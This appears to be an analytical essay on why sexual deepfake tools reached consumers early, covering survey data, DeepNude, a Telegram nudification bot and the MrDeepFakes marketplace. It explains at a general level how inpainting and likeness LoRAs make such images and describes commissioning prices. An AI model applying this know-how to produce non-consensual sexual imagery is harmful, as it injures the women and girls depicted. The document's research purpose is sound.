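# How demand shapes which AI misuse tools get built and sold: the evidence from sexual deepfakes

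## Sexual deepfakes and the question of what gets built first

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made with artificial intelligence (AI). Unless qualified, the term means one that the person shown never agreed to. Sexual deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means creating, taking, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without their consent. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, also classify AI-made images this way and include threats in their definition. They avoid the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies consent. Döring and Le (2026) keep the phrase but note that the practice also harms pornography performers, whose bodies and footage the makers use without asking. "Target" refers to the person whose likeness appears, whether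 or not she knows about it, and "perpetrator" to anyone who makes the image, shares it or threatens to.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes fraudsters who use faked video to get past identity checks, influence operations that use AI to produce false content, and underground markets that sell ready-made AI hacking tools. By contrast, nudification tools have been sold openly to ordinary consumers for years. These are websites, apps or bots that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites investigations that found more than 100 of them on the Apple and Google app stores. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in undressing women.

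*Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) repeats a 2023 count by the tech blog Security Hero in which 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. This figure makes the pattern look starker than it is because it covers only videos that people post. It leaves out cloned voices on phone calls and faked faces shown to a bank's camera, so it is a poor guide to the sexual share of all misuse. That still leaves the question of why sexual deepfakes, out of all the available uses, became a consumer trade so early.

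### How an image model alters a photo of one person

Most current image generators are diffusion models. The developer collects a very large set of captioned pictures, usually from the web. During training, the software adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove the noise with the caption as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and a line of text and produce a new picture. This general-purpose model is called a base model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, distinguish closed models, which people can use only through the developer's website or interface, from open models, which anyone can download, run and modify without the developer seeing what they do.

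A diffusion model can also rebuild one region of an existing photo to fit the rest, a technique called inpainting. If the region is clothing, the model fills it with a body composed from patterns in its training pictures. The face in the output is real, but the body is invented, because neither the photo nor the model contains information about what is under the clothes. The bodies a model can generate depend on the pictures its developer trained it on. According to an early study cited by Ding and colleagues, the 2019 undressing app DeepNude could not produce images of men because its training set contained only women.

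To place a person in an entirely new scene, a model needs to have learned her likeness, which the base model of a private individual's acquaintance will not have done. This is the job of a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that teaches an existing model something new. The method comes from work on language models, in *LoRA* (2021). A model's knowledge sits in large tables of numbers called weights. Take one such table, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary further training would adjust every entry. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction:

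W = W₀ + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than either d or k. With d and k at 1,000 and r at 8, the original table has a million entries and the correction has 16,000. This reduction made it easier to train a model to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found that making a LoRA of one person can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The technique isn't specific to faces or abuse, and it is also used to teach models drawing styles and types of object.

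Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, sort sexual deepfakes into three kinds: undressed photos, which keep most of the original picture; synthetic scenes, which are entirely new pictures; and short videos, typically generated from a single harmless still.

### Three meanings of "first"

The question of which misuse came first has at least three answers, because a technique can exist for years before anyone sells it. Nelson (1959), writing on the economics of invention, drew a general distinction between inventing a device and producing and using it.

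People could make fake nudes of real people long before AI. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that skilled Photoshop users could, with time, join one person's face to another's body. The first widely reported AI version dates from December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swapping model on pictures of famous women. Sale to the general public came later, and DeepNude is usually treated as the first example. Widespread use came later still. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research firm Graphika in which 34 providers of such images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, nearly six years after the Reddit episode.

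The dates of demonstration, sale and mass use need separate explanations. A demonstration takes only one capable person with an interest. A sale requires a seller who expects customers and can find hosting and a way to take payment. Mass use requires a low price, a product that takes no skill to use, and a way for buyers to hear about it. A technical breakthrough might therefore explain the jump in 2022 and 2023 without explaining why sellers had already picked this product in 2019.

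### Market size and criminal opportunity

Demand for a misuse is how many people want it, whom they want to target, and how much money or effort they will spend on it. Supply is whatever makes a tool possible and cheap to offer. On the supply side, Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images, including training datasets, models, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. Most of these serve other purposes and would exist without the abuse.

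Economists have argued for decades about whether supply or demand steers invention. Schmookler concluded in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* that technological progress depends closely on economic conditions, and developed the idea in the 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reduces the theory to two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread, flexible and responsive to profit. The second is that larger actual or potential markets attract more inventive effort, partly because they are more profitable and partly because more inventors run into the problem that needs solving. In Schmookler's patent data, which covered as many as 23 industries, those that invested more in equipment attracted more patents on equipment for their use, and investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in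 patents.

Scherer repeated the test with 15,112 patents from 443 large American corporations and a fuller list of 245 industries. The relationship held but was weaker. Investment accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in equipment patents, and the equivalent figure for industrial materials was only 15 to 20 percent. Differences in technological opportunity between industries also mattered. *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974) had already raised a similar objection, disputing Schmookler's assumption that inventions come equally easily in every industry.

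Patents and investment move together for many reasons, so neither study establishes causation. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) uses a cleaner test from pharmaceuticals. As the age of the American population changes, the market grows for some types of drug and shrinks for others, and drug companies don't control the births behind those changes. In the working-paper version, a 1 percent larger potential market brought 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in that category, including generics. The published article reports a large effect on non-generic drugs and on new molecular entities. Other estimates for medicines are much smaller, around half a percent or even a quarter of a percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

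This theory may apply only partly to abusive software. A new drug costs a great deal to develop, and a small market may never repay that cost. Putting an interface around a free image model costs far less, so a few thousand customers could be enough. The theory should therefore apply best to the years when nudification tools were hard to build. Once they are easy to build, market size should affect how many sellers enter and how hard they compete more than whether the product exists. Demand for abuse is also harder to measure because it has no equivalent of a population table, so researchers have to rely on what people admit in surveys and what they request in public.

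Routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a predatory crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, without a capable guardian. Cohen and Felson took the supply of motivated offenders as given and explained rising crime in postwar America by changes in daily life, such as homes left empty during the day and valuables that had become easier to carry. On this view, crime can rise steeply even if the number of people inclined to commit it stays the same.

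Researchers now apply Cohen and Felson's theory to sexual deepfakes. Döring and Le, for example, based their study of 134 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 on it. The motivated offender is the person who wants the image, and a suitable target is anyone with photos online. The guardian could be a law, a platform moderator, or a safeguard in the model (any measure that makes a misuse harder, rarer or less damaging). Someone using Schmookler's theory would look for a change in what people want, while someone using Cohen and Felson's would look for a change in what stops them.

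### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is that builders made these tools because many people wanted them. If so, when the same technology serves several misuses about equally well, the one that more people want, and will spend more on, should reach the market sooner. A market clearly existed before the AI. Hawkins and colleagues remark that people used Photoshop for the same purpose, and Döring and Le report a survey in which 3.2 percent of adults across three regions admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share AI versions. Their motives are less clear. Mahr argues that the aim is often to humiliate and assert power over the woman shown, and that the image can do this even if viewers don't believe it is real.

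Early victims also don't reliably show whom users wanted to target. Older face-swapping tools required skill and many source pictures, which were mainly available for famous women. Cui and colleagues found that private individuals made up 55.8 percent of the targets on one anonymous image board in early 2026, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. They attribute the difference to easier tools and to a forum where users can ask for what they want. But some of the gap must come from site rules, since a major site in the earlier research allowed only deepfakes of celebrities.

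The second explanation is technical ease and training data. Web pictures include a great deal of pornography, most of it of women, so a model trained on them learns to make sexual images as a by-product. If so, abuse should concentrate on models whose developers left sexual material in the training data and released the model openly, and should be scarce on filtered, closed models of similar quality. Two releases in 2022 come close to an experiment. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 behind a closed interface, after filtering its training data and blocking explicit requests. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a download, with a content filter that users could disable and training data that contained much sexual material. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people, while variants of Stable Diffusion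 became effective tools for it.

Public demand can hardly have changed between April and August, so the contrast is good evidence that supply decides where abuse happens. But the two releases differed in data, access and monitoring, and the comparison does not show which mattered most, or why users turned the open model to this purpose in particular. DeepNude shows how hard it is to separate the first two explanations. Its all-female training set is a technical reason why the app worked only on women. But Mahr attributes the design to developers who assumed a male audience, and if that is right, the data was itself a response to demand.

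The third explanation is weak law enforcement, the absent guardian. Fraud was a crime everywhere before voice cloning existed, but the law on fake nudes of adults was patchier. As late as 2025, Hawkins and colleagues described a British ban that covered spreading sexual deepfakes but not making them. Döring and Le now list Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries that have criminalised both. In the United States, federal law requires the removal of reported images, and Ding and colleagues find that several state laws punish "creation" without making clear who in the chain from model developer to app user counts as a creator. If weak law let the trade grow, then enforced bans on the tools should shrink it or at least push it off the open web. This is harder to test because some of the blocked misuse moves to another tool instead of stopping. Weak law also doesn't explain why this trade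 grew when many other unpleasant things were legal to sell in 2019 and nobody built a business on them.

Finally, sellers may have created much of their own market. If so, use should rise after a burst of advertising or press attention, even with no change in the technology, and fall when the advertising stops. The volume of promotion is certainly large. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that the two platforms sent over 5.7 million users to nudification apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Free publicity may have the same effect, and *It Takes a Forum* notes jumps in activity on technical forums after news coverage of DeepNude. But these jumps could have happened because the coverage gave people a new idea or because it told people who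 already had the idea that a tool now existed. Referral counts do not distinguish the two explanations. Doing so would take evidence of what the visitors had been searching for, or asking others to make, before the link appeared.

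## Who makes sexual deepfakes and who is shown in them

The 3.2 percent figure that Döring and Le report comes from an online survey that Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*. It covered 7,231 adults, about 2,400 each in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers chose these countries because earlier evidence showed heavy traffic to deepfake pornography there, so the results may not apply where traffic is lower. They asked people how many times since turning 18 they had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or digitally altered sexual image of another adult without that person's permission. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) gives rates of 6.1 percent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States.

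With samples of equal size, those rates average about 4.1 percent, not 3.2. The total makes sense if the countries were weighted by population, which gives almost exactly 3.2 percent. The same team weighted an earlier ten-country survey this way. The United States has nearly four-fifths of the people in the three countries, so the total mostly reflects the American rate. The British rate is more than twice the total.

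Many more people view sexual deepfakes than make them. Eighteen percent of respondents had deliberately viewed them, including 29 percent of men and 8 percent of women. Most viewers said they did so out of curiosity, and the next most common reasons were sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to feel amused or aroused, while women were more likely to feel empathy for the person shown and disgust at whoever made the image.

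Another 1.4 percent of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share sexual images altered without AI. Photo-editing software has existed for decades and easy AI tools for only a few years, yet more than twice as many people reported using AI. Some respondents may not know what software produced the image, and 0.5 percent said they did not. Even so, it looks as if AI tools drew in new people as well as those who were already doing this. A further 0.3 percent had threatened someone with an image that did not exist.

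### What the makers say they want

People who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off. People who had shared them mostly called it fun or a joke. But 22 percent of makers and 26 percent of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12 percent of makers and 20 percent of sharers said they did it for money.

These answers suggest that some of the demand arose only after the tools existed. One of the most common motives, wanting to experiment with an image generator, could not have existed before image generators did. People who are merely curious will also give up sooner if a tool costs money or takes an evening to install. The wish to humiliate a former partner is much older than AI, and people who have it will probably put up with more obstacles. If the answers are honest, cheap and easy tools should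 mostly add curious users to a smaller group of determined ones. But the answers may not be honest, because people also say "I was curious" or "it was a joke" to excuse something worse.

Interviews give that objection some support. For *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia. According to a summary in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026), perpetrators emphasised curiosity and victims emphasised money, but both groups described a wish to cause harm and encouragement from peers. Some men took part under pressure from other men, to display masculine power or to avoid becoming a target themselves. Interviews with ten perpetrators who agreed to take part can't show how common any motive is. But if perpetrators themselves talk about wanting to cause harm, the survey answers about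 jokes probably understate that motive.

G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido also surveyed 1,210 people in Spain aged 16 to 29 in June and July 2024. They asked about fake sexual content of people the respondent knew, such as relatives, friends, colleagues and classmates. Men were more likely to have made it, as the researchers expected. They had also expected the makers to be mainly heterosexual and under 20, but older respondents and those who were not heterosexual were more likely to have made it. So were those on the political right, while respondents with more education were less likely.

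The reasons respondents gave fell into two clusters. One consisted of seeking attention, trolling and flirting, and the other of not thinking about the consequences. This is weaker evidence about deepfakes than it looks, because one set of questions about motives went to anyone who admitted to any kind of digital sexual violence, and the other asked why people in general make such content rather than why the respondent did.

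The ten-country survey is also more useful than people's reasons for judging how much they would spend. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, questioned 16,693 adults in May and June 2023, when face-swapping was still the best-known method. They found that 0.6 percent had made deepfake pornography of an ordinary person and 0.5 percent had paid someone else to make it. These numbers are small, and the two groups may overlap. Still, paying was about as common as making, at a time when fewer than 30 percent of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography.

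There is also some evidence of unmet demand. In April 2025 the consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Of these, 79 had made a deepfake of any kind, including harmless ones, and another 182 had not but said they would. Among those 182, 51 wanted to make a sexual or intimate deepfake of someone they knew. That is roughly twice the number who had already made one, which was about 27 going by the percentages in Turner's report of the survey, *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds*. Many of the 51 would probably never do it, since it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical question, but they are the people whom a cheaper tool or a well-placed advertisement is most likely to persuade.

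### Partners, celebrities and the puzzle of male targets

In the three-country survey, perpetrators most often targeted a current or former sexual partner. A tool that needs thousands of published photos won't work on an ex-girlfriend with a private account, so these perpetrators are likely to want tools that need only a single holiday photo.

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, showed short invented scenarios to 7,231 people in the same three countries. Respondents found sexual deepfakes of an intimate partner more unacceptable than those of a celebrity, and images meant for distribution more unacceptable than images kept for personal use. In the 2023 survey, the target's fame made almost no difference. On a scale from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be), respondents rated paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person only 0.03 points higher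 than paying for one of a celebrity. The two results are compatible if people object more to partner deepfakes because they betray trust, since an "ordinary person" might be a stranger.

Crest described to respondents a person who makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it and then shares it with others after an argument. Thirteen percent said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9 percent were neutral. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who accepted such behaviour were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positively about AI and to hold views aligned with misogyny. Although 92 percent of the sample agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought having a phone stolen was worse.

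Questions like these leave respondents to imagine the victim. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2026) instead ran an experiment with 1,925 adults using digitally generated full-frontal images. They varied the victim's race and gender to compare how much blame and harm people saw in each case.

The oddest survey result is how often men are reported as targets. Nearly everyone who appears in the deepfake pornography posted online is a woman, but in the three-country survey, 56 percent of people who had shared sexual deepfakes reported images of men and 41 percent reported images of women. In the 2023 survey, men were also more likely than women to say that someone had made deepfake pornography of them (1.6 percent against 0.7 percent) or had threatened to spread it (1.6 percent against 0.8 percent). Men were more likely to report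 making such material too, at 1.5 percent against 0.6 percent of women.

Some of this is probably real. Men may be making crude images of their male friends, which would fit the "joke" motive and would rarely end up on a public website. Umbach and colleagues point to sexual extortion, where the threat works because the picture is not yet public, and which some earlier research found to be more common among men. They also note that actresses and singers, who make up most of the women in posted videos, seldom answer surveys. Surveys also count people, not images, so someone who sent one picture to a group chat counts the same as the creator Turner mentions who posted more than 1,800 videos.

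Men and women differ most in the harm they report. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, used the 2023 respondents to study every kind of image-based sexual abuse, including hidden filming and leaked pictures. Almost equal shares of men (22.7 percent) and women (22.3 percent) reported being victims. But among victims, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health and twice as likely to report that the perpetrator also abused them in other ways. Men were more likely to say they were OK with it or found it funny or flattering. One Australian man in his fifties or early sixties wrote, "We're all army boys who were having a laugh."

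That gap in harm helps explain why other kinds of evidence look so different. Döring and Le describe studies of social media in which people who posted as perpetrators were mainly men, while victims and bystanders were predominantly women, often from the perpetrators' own social circles. People who ask for help online are the ones who feel hurt, so a count of them will include a higher proportion of women than a count of everyone who has been deepfaked, even when both counts are accurate.

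### Teenagers and schools

The adult surveys leave out children, both as makers and as targets, but some of the best-documented cases happened in schools. In September 2023, in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, teenage boys used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make fake nudes of dozens of girls at their school. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido list similar cases from the Spanish press in León, Barcelona, Seville, Zaragoza, Huelva and Palma. Most involved boys targeting girls, and recurring features included blackmail and the sale of images.

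Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026) made the first attempt to measure the problem nationally among young people. For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026 about online sexual victimisation before they turned 18. ICMEC Australia, a child-protection organisation that helped fund the work, reports that AI featured in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse among the respondents.

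Another number from this study needs more care. As the Australian politician Kate Chaney (2026) notes in *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse*, at least one in 25 young Australians had either experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI or had a close friend who had. This is not a victimisation rate of 4 percent. Suppose each respondent has five close friends and the risk is the same for everybody and independent between friends. Then the chance p that any one person is a victim satisfies

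1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.04

which gives p ≈ 0.7 percent. Friends go to the same schools and one perpetrator often targets several of them, so the true figure is likely to be higher than that. But it could sit well below 4 percent. The category is also wider than sexual deepfakes, because it takes in adults who solicit children online, for example with the help of a chatbot or an altered voice.

The gender pattern among teenagers differs from that among adults. In a 2021 national study that Cubitt and colleagues use as their baseline, 10.9 percent of girls and 3.8 percent of boys said that someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18. Nudification tools were not yet widespread, so these figures mostly reflect real photographs. They suggest that the tools reached schools where the sharing of sexual images was already hurting girls far more often than boys.

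### South Korea and what police records can tell us

South Korea was the exception in the ten-country survey, where 24.0 percent of its women reported experiencing some form of image-based sexual abuse, against 13.6 percent of its men. In most of the other countries the difference was small or men reported more. For deepfake videos, 3.1 percent of South Koreans reported being a target, the second-highest rate after Australia. This was despite laws under which even viewing non-consensual intimate images could bring up to three years in prison. Umbach and colleagues take this as a sign that legislation alone doesn't stop the behaviour, since few people face prosecution and few know the law. One South Korean man told them in 2023 that deepfakes were "not yet controversial, but it can cause many social problems."

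Sexual deepfakes became controversial in South Korea in 2024, when the public learned of Telegram channels where users traded deepfakes of schoolgirls, university students and teachers. Police identified hundreds of suspects that year, most of them teenagers. Hardly any of these suspects could have appeared in the surveys of adults, so police records add evidence about people the surveys leave out. But the records don't show that most people who make sexual deepfakes in South Korea are teenagers.

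Police record someone as a suspect only after the target finds out about the image, she or someone close to her reports it, and the police work out who made it and are willing and able to treat that person as a suspect. Each step is easier when the maker is a classmate. Images circulate among people who recognise the girl, teachers and parents get involved, and if the original photo came from an account with 60 followers, there are only 60 people to ask about. A man of 35 who makes pictures of a colleague and keeps them on his laptop may never be noticed.

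Police records can overstate the share of offenders who are teenagers if police identify teenagers more often than adults. In a made-up example, 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults each commit one offence. If police identify one in ten of the teenagers and one in 40 of the adults, their records will contain 100 teenagers and 25 adults. Teenagers would then make up 80% of the suspects but only half of the offenders.

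Records can also undercount offenders. Some of the boys in the Spanish school cases were under 14 and so not criminally responsible, and a count of prosecutions would miss them. A police campaign can double the number of suspects in a year even when the number of offences has not changed. Many police forces also do not separate deepfakes from older offences. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Characteristics of image-based sexual abuse recorded by police* (2025) puts deepfakes in the same broad category as covert photography, the taking or creation of sexual images without consent, so the share involving AI cannot be worked out from the category's total.

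Self-reports have nearly the opposite weaknesses. They can count a 35-year-old perpetrator even if his victim knows nothing about the deepfake, but they miss people who lie or refuse to answer. The adult surveys also exclude teenagers, the age group that dominates the South Korean records. Police records and surveys both indicate that perpetrators are mainly male, and this agreement is good evidence because their errors have different causes. Neither source can establish what share of perpetrators are teenagers.

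### How far to trust the survey numbers

The British figures vary with the survey. Of the 79 people in Crest's sample who had made any deepfake, 34 percent had made a sexual one of someone they knew and 14 percent had made one of a stranger. That is 27 and 11 people, or between 1.6 and 2.2 percent of the whole sample, depending on how many did both. The British rate in Umbach and colleagues' three-country survey was 6.1 percent. That rate includes sharing and threats as well as making, which accounts for part of the gap, but it excludes images made with permission, which should have lowered it. Crest warns against generalising from its results to the wider population.

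All of these surveys drew their respondents from commercial panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small payments, and some of them click through without reading. Such careless answers hardly affect estimates of common behaviours, but they can badly distort estimates of rare ones. Suppose that 1 percent of adults have made a sexual deepfake, and that 3 percent of the panel answer at random and so tick "yes" half the time. About 2.5 percent of respondents will then say yes, and three in five of them will have answered at random. When researchers ask this group about motives and targets, many of the answers will be noise, which tends to split evenly between men and women. That might partly explain the 56 and 41 percent. YouGov, which ran the ten-country survey, screened out bots and people who answered too fast, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

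Crest's results on reporting look suspicious for the same reason. Roughly 100 respondents, or 6 percent of the sample, said they had been the victim of a sexual deepfake. Of these, 51 percent said they had gone to the police, 60 percent had contacted a support service and 61 percent had contacted the platform. But according to data from the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, only 4 percent of people who reported abuse to the helpline also reported it to the police. People who ring a helpline may well be less willing to involve the police, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 51 and 4 percent. Inattentive respondents would also produce roughly this pattern, with a little over half answering yes to each of the three questions.

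Survey estimates can also be too low. People hide behaviour they know to be shameful or illegal, even in an anonymous questionnaire, and those with the most to hide may stop when they see the topic. In 2023, Umbach and colleagues told respondents what the survey was about and let them leave, which they think may have lowered their estimates. In South Korea, an unusually high share of respondents identified as bisexual, which made the researchers suspect that the sample there was skewed. Until someone checks survey answers against records of actual use, nobody can say with any confidence whether concealment or careless clicking has the larger effect.

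The share of people counted as victims depends heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey, 8.0 percent of respondents said that someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, but only 1.2 percent of the same respondents said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them. The larger figure includes photographs and ordinary editing, while the smaller one covers only videos that the victim recognised as deepfakes.

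It is difficult to say whether the abuse has grown, because the two surveys covered different sets of countries and the later one also counted still images, which are what nudification tools mostly produce. Self-reported perpetration was 1.8 percent across the ten countries in the first survey and 3.2 percent across the three in the second. Two countries took part in both. The American rate was 2.6 percent each time, despite the wider definition and much easier tools, which is evidence against a sharp rise in the number of perpetrators. The Australian rate rose from 2.4 to 3.5 percent, a change barely distinguishable from chance with samples of this size.

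Both surveys also covered the whole period since respondents turned 18, and a lifetime total is poor at detecting change because it does not fall when people stop. A rate of 3.2 percent could reflect 1 percent of adults starting each year for about three years, or a single burst of experimenting that ended long ago. To see whether a ban or a new safeguard worked, researchers would need to ask repeatedly what people did in the past 12 months.

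Finally, many targets never learn that an image of them exists. In the 2023 survey, 1.0 percent of respondents said they had made deepfake pornography and 0.7 percent said they had shared it, so some makers evidently kept the results to themselves. Since an image must be made before it can be shared, more people should be targets of making than of sharing, probably by a good margin. Yet 1.2 percent of respondents said that someone had made such material of them and 1.3 percent that someone had shared it. The rates are this close because people mostly find out when a picture reaches them or someone they know. Victim surveys therefore count only the targets who have found out. If makers became more discreet, the measured victimisation rate would drop even if the number of women with fake nudes on somebody's phone stayed the same.

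## DeepNude and the deepfake forums

The Reddit users who began posting AI face-swaps in late 2017 mostly chose famous women, because the software needed many pictures of each face. At the time, it took hundreds of images and days of processing, according to Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* (2019). Reddit banned the group in 2018. A dedicated replacement, MrDeepFakes, launched a week later, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026).

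### DeepNude

DeepNude went on sale on 23 June 2019 as a program for Windows and Linux that anyone could install. It turned one photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. The free version covered part of the result with a large watermark, and the $50 version left only a small stamp reading "FAKE". Vice's reporters tried it on dozens of pictures and found that it did best on sharp photos of women already in swimwear and failed on odd angles or unusual clothing. When they gave it a photo of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva.

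DeepNude's maker, who called himself Alberto, had adapted pix2pix, an open-source program that Berkeley researchers released in 2017 to turn one kind of picture into another. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces pictures, another learns to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. Alberto told Vice that he had trained his version on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. He said he chose women because nude photos of them were easier to find online, and that he hoped to make a male version too.

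The creator's account of how he came to build DeepNude involves both demand and supply. The idea came from advertisements for X-ray glasses that he had seen as a child in magazines from the 1960s and 1970s. Decades later he saw a network turn a daytime photo into a night scene and realised that the same method could make a dressed person appear naked. The profit motive came last, after failed start-ups had left him short of money. He seems to have done no market research. *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (Cole, 2019) quotes the withdrawal statement, in which the makers said they had expected a few sales a month. He gave his account to a reporter, though, so he had reason to stress curiosity over profit.

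Vice published its article on 26 June, and the traffic crashed the program's server. The next day the makers withdrew the program, saying people were too likely to misuse it and they did not want to make money this way. They also promised refunds, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

After the seller withdrew DeepNude, copies of the program continued to spread. By 2 July, The Register (2019) reported that developers were trying to reverse-engineer it, either to improve it or to release it as open source. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed the copies it found, but Thalen noted in *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* that others were still spreading. According to a report carried by Canal Meio, one of the removed projects contained only the core algorithm, without a user interface. The algorithm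 was enough for anyone who wanted to build a new product around it.

The makers' scruples about money may not have lasted either. *When Tech Goes Bad. Revenge Porn Explodes with Deepfakes* says they sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000 on 19 July. At $50 a copy, the buyer would have needed 600 sales to recover the price, while pirated copies were free.

By then a successor was already running. *Automating Image Abuse*, a 2020 report by Sensity, a security firm that tracks deepfakes, describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that launched on 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude disappeared. According to Nordot, it ran on an open-source version of DeepNude. Users sent it a photo and got a nude back within minutes. The basic service was free, and extras such as skipping the queue started at 100 roubles (about $1.50), according to a press account in the AI Incident Database.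 A year later the bot's seven channels had 103,585 members in total, though many people probably joined more than one. The main channel alone had 45,615.

The bot still worked only on women. ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women* gives Sensity's count of about 104,852 women whose fake nudes users had shared publicly by the end of July 2020. That total excludes images that users kept or shared privately.

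### Publicity and the people who were already asking

The Vice article was critical, but it also publicized DeepNude. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025) reports that mentions of DeepNude on the board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual material peaked at 4,705 in the week after the article. In August 2021, when the British MP Maria Miller called for a ban on another app, Google searches for that app and similar products also jumped.

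Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that users of 4chan's request board had long asked one another for fake nudes made with Photoshop. This suggests that at least some of the people posting in June 2019 already wanted such images before they learned from the news about a faster way to get them. DeepNude's withdrawal may also have added to the spike in mentions, since people who could no longer buy the program had to ask someone who owned a copy. But the 4,705 mentions could come from far fewer people, and nobody knows how many of them had arrived that week because of the article.

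### The 2019 count

The best-known figures from this period come from *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by Deeptrace, which later renamed itself Sensity. The report counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 percent of them as pornographic. All the people shown in the pornographic videos it analysed were women, nearly all of them entertainers. Most of the people in the non-pornographic videos, which were on YouTube, were men.

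Like the later figure of 98 percent, this figure covers only publicly posted videos. Deeptrace's data on who appeared in them came from dedicated pornography sites and YouTube channels, so site rules may partly explain the high share of entertainers. DeepNude produced still pictures, so nothing made with it could be counted in the total.

Answers from the Telegram bot's members at almost the same time give a very different picture. Asked whom they used it on, 63 percent named private individuals they knew and 16 percent named celebrities or influencers. The respondents were self-selected and came from one service with mainly Russian and Eastern European users, so the exact split means little. Still, many people clearly wanted to make fake nudes of acquaintances by 2020, two years before image generators improved sharply, and counting posted videos could not have revealed this.

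### MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes became the largest public site for sexual deepfakes. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public data in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. The site then held 42,986 videos of 3,803 people, with more than 1.5 billion views. It had grown slowly until 2021 and rapidly afterwards.

The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who together accounted for over 95 percent of the videos. Of these people, 95.3 percent were women, more than half were actors, about a third were American, and 11 percent were Korean, many of them pop singers. Only 43 were political figures. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, and the threshold for social media personalities was 100,000 followers on most platforms. But 271 of the 1,942, or 14 percent, fell well short of the threshold, and the researchers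 found no online presence for 29. Two users had together posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, few of whom had any following. Some targets may have deleted their accounts because of the abuse, which would make them look more obscure than they were.

The site also had a forum where members could commission videos. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. Sellers answered 94.7 percent of the paid requests, typically within 16 hours, compared with five days for unpaid ones. Advertised prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500 for a scene so difficult that a moderator recommended hiring a special-effects professional. Moderators warned buyers that anything under $50 would be poor work. Buyers offered more for male targets, because few people had collected the necessary pictures of men.

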